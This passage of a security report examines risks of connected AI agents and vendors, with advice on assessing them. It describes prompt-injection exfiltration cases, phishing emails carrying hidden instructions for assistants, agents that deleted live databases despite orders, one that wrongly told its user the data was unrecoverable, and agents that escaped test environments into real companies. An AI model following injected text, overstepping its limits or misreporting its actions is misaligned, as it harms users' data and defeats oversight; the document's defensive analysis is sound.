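Salesforce's fix blocked one route for data to leave its system but did not stop Agentforce from treating a visitor's text as an instruction. Willison, who had collected dozens of such flaws by mid-2025, found that vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route out, and most did so promptly. This is the practical choice because an assistant that could not read private data or outside text would be of little use.

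Lists of approved addresses identify services that the vendor trusts, but strangers may be able to use those services too. This weakness shows up in several cases. In January 2026 researchers at PromptArmor tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which by default could send data only to certain addresses, including Anthropic's own. According to Willison, the researchers got the agent to upload a user's files to Anthropic's address with an attacker's key, which put them in the attacker's Anthropic account.

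Microsoft's similarly named Copilot Cowork had a different flaw in May. It could email the user's own inbox without approval, and images in those emails could send data out when the user opened them. On June 4, 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) recorded another flaw that let an outsider extract information from Copilot by injecting commands, a year after the company announced it had fixed EchoLeak.

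OpenAI took a broader approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits the requests ChatGPT can make to outside servers. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that injected text may still reach the model and make its answers wrong. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended the mode only for people at elevated risk, because it removes some useful functions. Willison welcomed it but inferred that ChatGPT's ordinary settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker.

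### Attempts outside the laboratory

Criminals have begun to try the method. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the email security company Barracuda found real phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. The attackers aimed to manipulate both the person and any assistant that read the mailbox. Two months earlier, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack agents through the material those agents read.

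Alibaba Cloud, a large company that sells computing services, also sent AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. It said in December 2026 that it would stop. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the prompts were part of the company's measures against abuse of its service. An employer could treat an email from a stranger as untrusted but fail to apply the same caution to text from a supplier that its agent uses every day.

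These cases show that people have tried prompt injection outside demonstrations, but they are weaker evidence that it caused losses. To learn whether a hidden instruction in an email worked, an investigator would need a record of what the assistant did after reading it, and many companies that receive such emails will not have one.

### How often leading agents resist

The best agents have become much harder to fool. In August 2026 Anthropic published results from Trajectory Labs, a company it had commissioned to test two coding agents, its own Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The testers used the latest public versions as of July 17 and 72 scenarios they had kept from Anthropic, each with an attack hidden in material the agent would read. Willison reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. All three models ran in auto mode, in which the software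 checks the agent's actions itself instead of asking the user to approve them.

The true success rate may be above zero even though all 720 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, a true rate above about 0.4 percent would have produced at least one success at least 95 percent of the time. But the test made ten attempts at each of only 72 scenarios. If attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 72 trials and can rule out only rates above about 4 percent. Both figures also assume that future attacks resemble the tested ones, but a real attacker looks for something the testers did not try.

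Even a low success rate matters because sending another email costs almost nothing. If one attempt in 1,000 works, an attacker who emails 50,000 employees with vulnerable assistants can expect about 50 successes. Willison has long argued that a defense that stops 99 percent of attacks fails by the standards of application security, because attackers will find the remaining 1 percent.

Willison wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result and suggested a harder case. A software package's instructions could ask the agent to fetch a second package before running the tests. The request would look like an ordinary programming step because many legitimate packages do the same, but the second package could steal the data. The result is also weak evidence about Marta's assistant, which might use the same Claude model but would not necessarily have the checks that Anthropic built into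 Claude Code.

That summer, Anthropic's ordinary Claude chat assistant also had a flaw that let a website extract personal details about its user. A rule meant to stop Claude from writing private data into a web address limited it to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul, a researcher, built a website where each link stood for a letter and got Claude to spell out what it remembered about its user, including name, home city and employer, by following one link after another. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it removed Claude's ability to follow such links.

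### Damage with no attacker

An AI agent can also do damage without prompt injection. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing it. Lemkin wrote on X that he had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. It nevertheless deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he later did.

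Replit had given the agent access to the live database because the agent needed a database to build the application. Lemkin's order to stop was only text in the prompt, so the agent could still delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. This change limits what the agent can reach, whether or not it obeys instructions.

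A similar loss in April 2026 set off a public argument about who was responsible. Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, wrote on X on April 25 that an AI agent had wiped out three months of customer data in nine seconds. He blamed Cursor, the coding tool he was using, and Anthropic's model Claude Opus, among others. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), reports that much of the online reaction went against Crane.

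The critics had a point, because an agent that cannot reach live data cannot delete it. But people connect agents so that they don't have to supervise every step, and nobody could have stepped in during those nine seconds anyway. A vendor that sells such a product can expect customers to give it too much access. Vercel and Context.ai had a similar argument.

Agents have also caused damage outside coding. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production company's server and reportedly erased a finished season, along with months of work. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells products to control AI agents, and without knowing how many agents are in use, we can't tell from its total how often they cause damage. Still,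 with that many cases, it is hard to dismiss Lemkin's and Crane's experiences as freak accidents.

Asking a person to approve each action offers limited protection because people approve too readily. In a study included in Anthropic's August results, 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the developers refused it. According to Anthropic, auto mode would have blocked 89 percent of the same commands, but would still have let through about one in nine.

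### Why the logs may show nothing wrong

Investigators of the Drift and Klue thefts could look for unfamiliar internet addresses and software labels, because the attackers used the tokens from their own machines. When an outsider manipulates Marta's assistant, the requests still come from the vendor's usual servers and software. Google's records would show the assistant reading an invitation, opening a contract and sending an email, all of which Marta had authorized.

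The order of events does not reliably distinguish a theft from a legitimate request either. If Marta asks her assistant to find a contract and send it to a customer, the log could look just like the log of a theft, because access logs do not normally record whose instructions the assistant was following. Similarly, the records of a deletion can show that an authorized agent removed a database, but not that its user had told it to leave everything alone.

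An AI agent with permission to read confidential files and permission to email outsiders can email those files to outsiders without breaking either rule. This is possible because ordinary access control judges each request separately, as Muruaga (2026) explains in *Bounded Agents*. OAuth does not fill this gap, because a token's contents stay fixed whatever the agent decides to do, as Ibrahim and Li (2026) explain in *Overlaying Governance*.

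Muruaga measured what happens once a model has given in to an attack. Using AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks and attacks, Muruaga inserted the attacker's chosen action directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the model could not refuse it. Without extra controls, between 75 and 100 percent of attempted data thefts succeeded, depending on the setting. Rules against dangerous combinations of actions reduced this to zero in the same tests but made the agent somewhat less useful.

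A fuller record would help investigators. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes and each use of a tool. Failed requests are especially worth checking, because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack. With that record, Marta's employer could find the invitation that started the theft. But the vendor, not the employer, normally holds the prompts, and a complete archive of them would be as attractive to thieves as the transcripts stored at Fireworks AI.

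All of these failures can happen even when the vendor has good security. Microsoft and Salesforce lost no credentials through EchoLeak or ForcedLeak, and while both flaws were open, an auditor could have found the companies' servers well protected and their tokens encrypted. The customer can also create the danger after the audit. If Marta's employer connects the assistant to a public inquiry form next month, a product that can already read and send her mail will start receiving text from strangers, with no change at the vendor.

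## How much of this problem is due to AI?

EchoLeak and ForcedLeak could not have happened without AI, because both depended on a language model following instructions in a stranger's text. The Drift thefts needed only stored tokens. People in the security industry disagree about which kind of case better represents the risk. Some see most of the incidents as ordinary credential thefts from companies that happen to sell AI. Others argue that AI products require more access than older software, spread faster inside companies and behave less predictably, and that attackers now use AI to work faster.

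### Token thefts before AI agents

In April 2022 GitHub announced that somebody had used stolen OAuth tokens to download private code from dozens of organizations. GitHub had issued the tokens to Heroku, which hosts applications, and Travis CI, which automatically tests code. Neither service was an AI agent, but developers had connected both to GitHub much as Marta connected her assistant to Google. The thief didn't need the developers' passwords.

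Arcade (2026), which sells software that manages agents' access to other services, groups the Vercel breach with those thefts and a 2023 incident at CircleCI, another code-testing service. In Arcade's account, a small company had stored powerful tokens for many users in one place, and an attacker broke in. The attacker did not use prompt injection or exploit a flaw in a model or in MCP.

One way to test this view is to imagine each product without its model. If Klue's Battlecards had been a plain database of notes about competitors, the attacker could still have collected the same Salesforce tokens from it. The theft from Context.ai would also have worked if the Vercel employee had given an ordinary product the same access. But the employee might not have done so, since few ordinary office tools need permission to act across a whole Google account.

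In the Composio breach, the company's internal automation had enough standing authority to let an intruder move from one trusted system to the next. In a post written afterward, "Let's stop blaming the agents", Brazill, of the access-control company P0 Security, argues that such authority is dangerous whether a confused agent or a knowledgeable attacker uses it. Brazill recommends separating the systems and authorizing each action.

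Arcade and P0 Security both sell access controls, so each has a commercial reason to describe the problem as one of access. Their argument is a good one about how to fix the problem, but it explains less about the cause. Composio held so many connections largely because people building agents wanted another company to handle them. The intruder also got in through a monitoring tool that Composio itself calls "agentic".

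### Do AI products ask for broader access?

Arcade accepts part of the opposing case. A single-purpose product can request the few scopes it needs, but an agent that might send mail, write documents, search files and post messages requests the scopes for all of these, often because its makers don't know in advance which tools a user will want. A thief who takes the agent's tokens from the vendor can then do them all.

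The reasoning is plausible, but Arcade supports it with only one case and no measurements. Arcade also has an interest in the conclusion, because its product requests permissions separately for each tool. A tool with a narrow purpose can still have broad access. The thief who broke into Klue, for example, took millions of records from one customer.

A proper test of AI's contribution would compare the permissions requested by AI products with those requested by older products that do the same job, and weight each request by the number of people who accepted it. Google and Microsoft could run this comparison because they record the permissions users grant on their platforms. A list of the permissions each application can request would be less useful, since many users never turn on the functions that need the widest access.

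Even if the comparison favored Arcade, it would mainly show that each theft does more harm. Thefts might also become more frequent, because a store of more powerful tokens is a better target, but showing that would require separate evidence.

### How quickly employees adopt AI tools

The evidence on adoption is stronger. The American telecommunications company Verizon publishes an annual study of data breaches. Its *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that the share of employees who frequently use AI tools rose from 15 to 45 percent in a year.

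According to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026), 45 percent of employees regularly use AI on company devices, and 67 percent of those users, or about 30 percent of employees, do so through accounts that don't belong to the company. Some of them may have permission to use a personal account, so the share using AI without approval could be lower. The summary at the top of Verizon's announcement describes the full 45 percent as unapproved use, which appears to be a mistake.

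An employee can also use an AI tool without connecting it to company systems. Pasting source code into a chatbot sends its maker that text, but not a token for the company's repositories. Verizon's figures on data loss mostly concern this kind of copying. Its figure for browser extensions is more relevant here, because an extension can come with a lasting grant of access, as Context.ai's did. In the average company, more than 15 percent of users had installed AI extensions without authorization. Verizon's figures therefore show that employees took up AI very quickly, but not how many gave a vendor standing access to company data.

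### What the breach figures can show

Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) also reports that a third party was involved in 48 percent of breaches, up from 30 percent a year earlier. The study covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, and Verizon contrasts this breadth with reports based on a single vendor's data. Verizon sells security services too, but it pools information from many organizations, so its figures are less likely to reflect just one company's customers.

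The 48 percent figure covers much more than connected AI products. Munera explains that Verizon counts three kinds of case: a flaw in a product the victim uses, a theft from a supplier that holds the victim's data, and an intruder who enters the victim's systems through a supplier's connection. The total therefore includes companies hacked through a faulty firewall as well as the victims of Drift, and the published figures do not separate AI vendors from other suppliers.

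The timing also makes AI agents unlikely to explain the whole rise. The share had already doubled from 15 to 30 percent in the previous edition, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). Tech.co's *Verizon Study* (2025) dates that edition's data to the year ending October 31, 2024, just before Anthropic introduced MCP. Agents may have contributed to the next increase, which was 18 percentage points compared with 15 the year before, but something else had started the trend.

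A list of published incidents can't show whether an AI vendor is more likely than another supplier to lose its customers' tokens, because nobody knows how many connections were in use. Suppose attackers stole tokens from 20 AI vendors in one year, when companies had a million connections to such vendors' products, and from 60 two years later, when they had six million. Thefts would have tripled, but the number per million connections would have fallen from 20 to ten. Composio is unusual in having published enough to estimate how many connections it has. Without similar figures from other vendors and from the platforms, the incidents can show only how these attacks work and how much harm one can do.

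### Agents that do something nobody planned

Attackers have used prompt injection to steal credentials from AI companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in the environment where an AI vendor automatically ran its evaluations. This gave the attacker the credentials held there, including the vendor's production keys for several companies' models. The attacker used those keys to keep attacking the vendor and others, then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic also saw several attackers use prompt injection to take model keys from companies that had built services on other firms' models.

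These thefts are stronger evidence than the phishing emails with hidden instructions, because working credentials were stolen. A conventional test server would not have followed instructions written in ordinary language. But the credentials were keys for AI models, and Anthropic does not report that the attacker used them to enter customers' mailboxes or files. It also does not say how many of the 30 companies lost anything.

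AI agents have also broken into companies by accident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organizations during security tests that were supposed to stay in isolated environments (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). In October an outside researcher's agent did something similar to WorkOS, which sells login systems and integrations to other software companies.

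According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the agent first reached one of the company's internal tools on October 25. Sales staff used the tool to look up customers, and it drew on several systems that held customer records, support discussions and messages. On October 30 the agent copied records in bulk. After the copying had ended, an employee noticed unusually heavy use of one of the connected systems. WorkOS then took the tool off the public internet and revoked or replaced the credentials for the connected services.

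The agent took business contact details, account histories and excerpts from sales calls, support discussions and customers' Slack conversations. WorkOS says only its sales and support data was affected. On November 4, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) grouped the case with attacks by hackers. Two days later, WorkOS announced that a security researcher had come forward. The researcher had been running cybersecurity benchmarks with a system called ARTEX when the agent escaped its test environment. An independent forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs, so the attribution to the researcher's agent is well supported. There is only the researcher's word that they deleted the data and shared it with nobody.

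The agent didn't need a stolen token because WorkOS had left the tool's API open to the internet, and the API accepted a predictable credential meant for programmers' own computers. The API also had no limit on the speed of requests, and WorkOS's monitoring missed the agent for five days. An ordinary script could have taken the same records the same way. Unusually, by WorkOS's account, the researcher never meant to involve the company. A company needs the same defenses against such an agent as against a thief, but it can't assume that somebody chose it as a target.

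### Do attackers work faster with AI?

Anthropic's report describes several fast attacks by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters. One attacker broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker then copied more than 2,100 sets of Microsoft login tokens, covering more than 40 companies, in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. In another case, the attacker went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud environment in about three hours.

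Unlike most investigators, Anthropic can see what these attackers asked Claude to do. But it chose to report its most notable cases, which it says are not typical. It also doesn't estimate how long the same attacks would have taken without AI. Some steps can be fast without AI, such as the bulk export from Cloudflare's Salesforce account.

AI probably saves more time before the export, when an intruder has to figure out an unfamiliar system. Anthropic writes that operators often set a general goal, such as retrieving certain data, and left Claude to study the system, write the programs and keep trying. Many did not understand the systems they had entered. This agrees with Cloudflare's later account of the Drift attacker, who apparently used AI to find the most valuable tables.

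For its 2026 study, Verizon worked with Anthropic to analyze 793 people or groups that had misused Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. Munera reports that the typical one sought help with about 15 attack techniques, and that at least 55 known malicious programs could already perform the median technique. Fewer than 2.5 percent of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Verizon concluded that attackers were mainly using AI to automate methods that defenders already knew how to detect. Anthropic reached a compatible conclusion from 832 banned accounts. The most dangerous users differed from the rest in their ability to coordinate many steps rather than in their technical skill. Both datasets come from Anthropic and cover almost the same period, so their agreement is hardly independent confirmation.

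The conclusion that AI mainly helps attackers repeat old methods faster may already be too cautious, because an attacker with a supply of unknown flaws can do more than that. Anthropic's September report, which covers activity up to August 2026, describes Chinese-speaking operators whose automated research produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a single month.

Companies that sell defenses give more dramatic figures. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) states that the fastest attackers stole data four times as quickly in 2025 as before, but this doesn't show how a typical attack changed. IBM found that attackers used AI in one in four breaches, 56 percent more than in 2025, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). IBM's figure includes deepfake impersonation and AI-enabled malware, so it doesn't show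 how often AI helped someone use a vendor's tokens.

Attacks that take less effort could matter more to AI vendors than faster ones. Shao (2026) points out in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* that skilled attackers used to concentrate on valuable targets because each attack took so much effort. They might once have overlooked a startup with ten employees and access tokens for 300 customers. If an agent can try one method on 30 companies in four days, being small protects a vendor much less.

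### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, AI agents got into Anthropic's internal systems through software it had bought from other companies. Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former employees of the US Department of Government Efficiency, ran the agents under an Anthropic program that rewards outsiders for finding flaws. The public accounts come from a draft of Cathedral's report, which the Washington Post reviewed, and from Anthropic's statements.

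Cathedral says its agents needed less than 12 hours to find ways in. Anthropic says the researchers had first spent several days trying unsuccessfully to break into its own software (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). They then turned to commercial software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. The 12-hour figure therefore excludes the failed attempts, and nobody has published a comparison with human testers working on the same software.

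According to Cathedral, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which included business contacts and some basic user account records. It said the researchers did not reach source code, model weights (the trained values that make up a model) or Claude users' conversations. The two accounts are largely consistent, because meeting transcripts and Slack messages can be sensitive without containing any of those things.

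Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Cathedral benefits from an alarming result because it sells AI security tools, and Anthropic has reason to play down the intrusion.

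The Post also asked Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, to review the draft. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report on the Post's story. He said outside applications connected to company systems are a difficult problem everywhere, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed they had fixed it, and says it has found no sign that anyone else used the flaws.

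The agents' speed is good evidence that AI can help an attacker find a way in through a supplier. We can infer little from it about whether AI vendors are riskier than other suppliers, because neither company has named the vendors or explained the flaws. The software could have been an AI meeting assistant like Marta's or an ordinary payroll program.

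## What should a company check before it connects an AI vendor?

Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's business systems through software that Anthropic had bought. A company has the most control over such software before connecting it, when it can still ask questions, limit the software's access or pick another product. Many companies already assess vendors at this stage, but security teams designed the usual assessment for software that behaves the same way until a programmer changes it.

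### What the usual assessment establishes

The assessment normally starts with a questionnaire. The customer sends the vendor a spreadsheet of perhaps 200 questions, such as whether it encrypts stored data and requires a second factor at login. The answers show what the vendor is willing to put in writing, but they don't prove it is true, because the vendor answers for itself and customers seldom check more than a few answers.

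In a SOC 2 report, an outside accounting firm compares the vendor's controls with criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, commonly six to twelve months. To test this, the auditor might pick 25 former employees and check that the vendor closed each one's account. The vendor decides which of its products the report covers, so a customer should look for the AI product by name in the description of the audited system. The vendor may also leave out its suppliers' controls.

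Certification to ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard, shows that the vendor has a system for identifying security risks, deciding what to do about each and checking the results. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to managing AI. A vendor can follow either standard and still make a bad decision about a risk.

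In a penetration test, the vendor pays specialists to try to break into its systems. No other part of the assessment involves an attack, and the test can uncover flaws that no form would. But testers examine only what the vendor asks them to, usually for a week or two. A team hired to attack the vendor's website might never examine its GitHub credentials. Intruders used such credentials at both Salesloft and Klue.

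Customers then repeat the assessment, often once a year. The Drift attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and took customers' records in August. A customer that reviewed its vendors every January would have assessed Salesloft two months before that access began and not again until five months after the theft.

These checks don't show how an AI agent will behave after the vendor changes it. Suppose Marta's meeting assistant passes the assessment in January. In March the vendor switches to a new model, in April it rewrites the standing instructions sent to the model with every request, and in May it adds a tool for sharing files. The encryption, logins and certificate stay the same, and an auditor may find that a manager properly approved all three changes. But if a tester in January saw the assistant ignore an instruction hidden in an invitation, that result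 applied to a different model with different tools. The new version may resist such instructions better or worse. Marta may not see a new consent screen, because the agent can use the new tool with permissions she has already granted.

### Questions drawn from the incidents

A better assessment asks for facts that the vendor has to look up, and concentrates on things that have already gone wrong elsewhere.

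According to Google's analyst, a single stolen token at Salesloft led to the tokens of every organization linked to Drift. A customer should ask where the vendor stores its tokens, whether an integration platform holds them, and which people, programs and credentials can read all customers' tokens at once. It should also ask which service decrypts the tokens and who can change that service's code. Encryption alone is not enough, because Klue's attacker added code to the service that had to decrypt the tokens.

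Klue's attacker got in with a credential that was about four years old. A customer would have learned more by asking Klue when it created its oldest active credential with access to production code, and when anyone last used it, than by asking whether Klue removed unused credentials. Klue would probably have said that it did.

The customer should also look for old credentials of its own. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security, quoted in *AI Autopsy* (Pages, 2026), says people try a tool, forget about it and leave the company, but the access they granted remains, with whatever scopes the tool requested. Blasco, whose company sells software for managing such connections, recommends that only administrators approve outside applications. The article also advises companies to track these grants continuously, since a yearly audit can leave a forgotten one in place for months.

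A customer should ask the vendor to list every action its agent can take without a person's approval, and to explain what enforces approval for the rest. If the only safeguard is an instruction to the model, the customer should assume the agent can act without approval. Jason Lemkin told Replit's agent to stop making changes, and it deleted his database anyway. The vendor can demonstrate its safeguards in a test account by telling the agent to delete a record and showing the customer what stops it.

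A company should ask which other companies will receive its prompts, files or tokens, and how long each keeps them, because Notion's chats were stolen from Fireworks AI. It should also ask whether the vendor can restrict its requests to named providers, because one router secretly forwarded some of its traffic to a marketplace.

After the Drift thefts, McDermott advised clients to identify which of their vendors handle sensitive information, such as keys and system settings, through ordinary communications, and to consider asking those vendors whether any of it sits in an application connected to Drift. A company that had never used Drift could find out this way whether it was exposed through a vendor. FINRA likewise told brokerage firms to find out whether they or their critical vendors used Klue.

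Finally, the customer should ask whether the vendor will supply a log of each action an agent takes, the request behind it and the material the agent had read, since the platform's own records don't show why an agent acted. It should also ask how long the vendor keeps this log and whether the customer can copy the entries automatically into its own systems. If customers have to request logs by email after an incident, a vendor with several hundred affected customers may take days to reach the last of them.

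### When to repeat the review

A vendor may change its model several times a year, and no customer can repeat the whole assessment each time. It makes sense to decide in advance which parts of the assessment to repeat after each kind of change.

The customer should revisit the relevant questions before the agent gets a new permission, tool or source of text from outsiders, or a new supplier starts receiving data, because each can change what a thief or a hidden instruction could do. A new model or new instructions change how the agent behaves with the access it already has, so running the same test after each such change is more useful than sending another questionnaire. The customer could set up a test account, send it 20 emails with hidden instructions and see whether the agent follows any of them. If it follows none, the true rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, so a test this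 small can catch only a serious deterioration.

Breaches, takeovers and product closures at the vendor matter too. Salesloft bought Drift the year before the thefts, and the intruder at OpenCode got into an old system that the company was shutting down.

Vendors announce some of these changes. For example, Salesloft's security page has a notice that 1Mind has become a subprocessor for services that include Drift. A subprocessor is a supplier that handles customers' personal data on the vendor's behalf. Such a notice is of little use unless someone at the customer company reads it and has the authority to object.

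The vendor can't announce a change that the customer makes, such as connecting the assistant to a public inquiry form, so the person adding the connection has to ask for a review.

### A worked example: an AI sales assistant

Suppose a vendor with 35 employees offers the 60 salespeople at Marta's company an AI assistant that would read their mail, update customer records in Salesforce and write to customers. The vendor requests full access to all 60 mailboxes and every Salesforce record. Its SOC 2 report is in order. The company's security team asks its own questions and gets these answers.

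| Question | Vendor's answer | Employer's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the tokens? | At an integration platform; two engineers hold the API key | A break-in at either company could expose every mailbox |
| Which old credentials still work? | One from a trial 14 months ago, which the vendor now deletes | Acceptable, with another check in three months |
| What can the agent do unapproved? | Send mail and edit records, though an administrator can turn off both | Turn off both |
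| Who else receives data? | One model company, which keeps prompts for 30 days | Acceptable if the contract names it |
| Which changes will the vendor announce? | New suppliers, but not new models | The employer tests the agent every month |
| What logs are available? | Every action, exported daily, without prompts | Enough to see what the agent did, but not why |

Approving the request as it stands would give the agent private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out, which together make data theft possible. Even without the mailboxes, strangers' text could still reach the agent through a web form that feeds into Salesforce, as the researchers showed with ForcedLeak.

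The employer decides on a restricted trial in which ten salespeople use the assistant for three months. It can read accounts, contacts and open deals, but not support cases, where customers may have pasted passwords. It has no access to mailboxes, so a salesperson who wants help with a reply pastes in that one exchange, gets a draft and sends it from an ordinary mail program. The vendor also has to stop the chat window from loading images from outside addresses, since EchoLeak sent data out that way.

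If someone steals the tokens during the trial, they could take contacts, prices and details of deals, roughly what Huntress lost through Klue, but not years of mail. Without access to mail, the assistant can't record emails or follow up on its own, and those may be the features the sales director wanted to buy. After three months, the employer can decide separately whether to add access to mail, using a record of what the assistant did during the trial.

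The employer should refuse if the vendor can't say who holds the tokens or if nobody can turn off sending. If the assistant needed only company names and industries to prepare call lists, the employer could approve it after a short check. After a refusal, an administrator should block the product, because salespeople who want it may otherwise connect it themselves, as an employee apparently did at Vercel.

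### How the risk adds up across vendors

An assessment normally deals with one vendor at a time, but each approval adds to the company's total risk. Suppose every vendor has a 2 percent chance of a breach in any year. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody has published a reliable rate for AI vendors. Each vendor then has a 98 percent chance of getting through the year. If the breaches are independent, so that one makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all ten of a company's vendors get through is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times:

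0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817

The chance of at least one breach is therefore 1 − 0.817, or about 18 percent. With 50 vendors it is about 64 percent.

AI vendors often aren't independent, because several may use the same integration platform, hosting company or model provider. Suppose a company connects ten vendors that all use one platform, and that the platform and each vendor's own systems each have a 1 percent chance of a breach in a given year. Each connection then has about a 2 percent chance of being exposed. The chance that at least one is exposed is about 10.5 percent, compared with about 18 percent if the vendors had independent 2 percent risks. But there is now a 1 percent chance that a platform breach exposes all ten at once. If the vendors were independent, the chance of all ten being exposed in the same year would be about one in a hundred quadrillion.

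When vendors share suppliers, a company will have a breach to deal with less often than the 18 percent figure implies, but its worst year can be much worse. A security team that could handle one compromised vendor may not manage ten in the same week. The team can find shared suppliers by comparing its vendors' supplier lists, if it asked for them.

One breach may also lead to another. ShinyHunters said it used secrets from the Drift theft to reach Gainsight's customers. If that is true, the risks were linked for a company that used both products.

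### What to put in the contract

A contract can affect how soon the customer learns of a theft. The event that triggers the notice deadline often matters more than the number of hours allowed. Suppose a vendor suspects on March 1 that an intruder has copied its tokens, and its investigators confirm this three weeks later. With a clause that requires notice within 24 hours of a suspected theft, the customer would hear by March 2. A clause that allows 72 hours from a "confirmed breach" could delay the warning until March 25. The clause should also mention credentials explicitly. Otherwise, the vendor might argue that it has lost tokens but no customer data, which could be true until someone uses the tokens to get that data.

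Audit rights let the customer inspect the vendor's systems or records. Few customers have the staff to inspect a vendor every year, and large vendors usually offer their SOC 2 report instead. A right to see evidence after an incident may be more useful. Salesloft published a summary of Mandiant's investigation, but a customer would want the findings about its own tokens, including when the attacker took them and which requests the attacker made with them.

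The contract should list the suppliers that receive the customer's data, require notice before the vendor adds one, and let the customer leave without a penalty if it objects. Without that right to leave, the customer would learn about new suppliers but have no way to act on an objection.

The contract's liability terms determine how much a customer can recover from the vendor after a breach. Vendors commonly limit their liability to the fees from the previous 12 months. If Marta's employer pays $24,000 a year for its sales assistant and spends $400,000 on investigators, lawyers and notices after a theft, it could recover at most $24,000 under such a limit. Customers can ask for a higher limit for data breaches, but it only helps if the vendor can pay. A 35-person vendor that owed $400,000 to each of 300 customers would need $120 million. Proof that the vendor is insured may therefore be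 worth more than a higher limit.

All of this assumes a contract exists. Vercel could not have negotiated terms with Context.ai because it didn't know it needed them.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, including the names and work addresses of business contacts. It usually treats the deploying organization as the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the vendor as a processor acting for it. Article 28 requires a written contract between them. The processor must follow the controller's documented instructions, get authorization before it brings in another processor, delete or return the data when the service ends, and allow audits. The processor remains fully liable to the controller if another processor it brings in fails to protect the data.

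Article 33 requires the controller to notify the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The processor must notify the controller "without undue delay", but the article sets no limit in hours, so the contract has to set one.

The European Commission has proposed giving controllers 96 hours to report data breaches and setting a reporting threshold aimed at higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. According to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, some incidents that companies must report today might then go unreported, and the EU's data protection authorities supported both changes in February 2026. Member states were still discussing a compromise text that May, according to the Council of the European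 Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

Banks, insurers and other financial companies in the EU have more detailed duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). In *DORA Contract Compliance*, the law firm Bird & Bird counts about 25 requirements for these companies' contracts with technology suppliers. Most are in Article 30, which Springlex's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022) reproduces. Every contract must state where the supplier will process and store data, and the supplier must give notice before moving the data. The supplier must also help when an incident affects its service, free of charge or at a price agreed beforehand.

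DORA requires stricter contract terms if the service supports a "critical or important" function. The supplier has to report developments that could seriously affect the service, take part in the customer's security tests and accept inspections and audits. The contract must also give the customer time to move elsewhere. A bank's payment system would clearly qualify, while an AI sales assistant might not, even if it could read the whole sales department's mail. This is because the legal category depends on what the service does for the bank, not on the scopes that determine what a stolen token can reach. A bank that applies the stricter terms only where DORA requires them could therefore leave out some of its most exposed connections.

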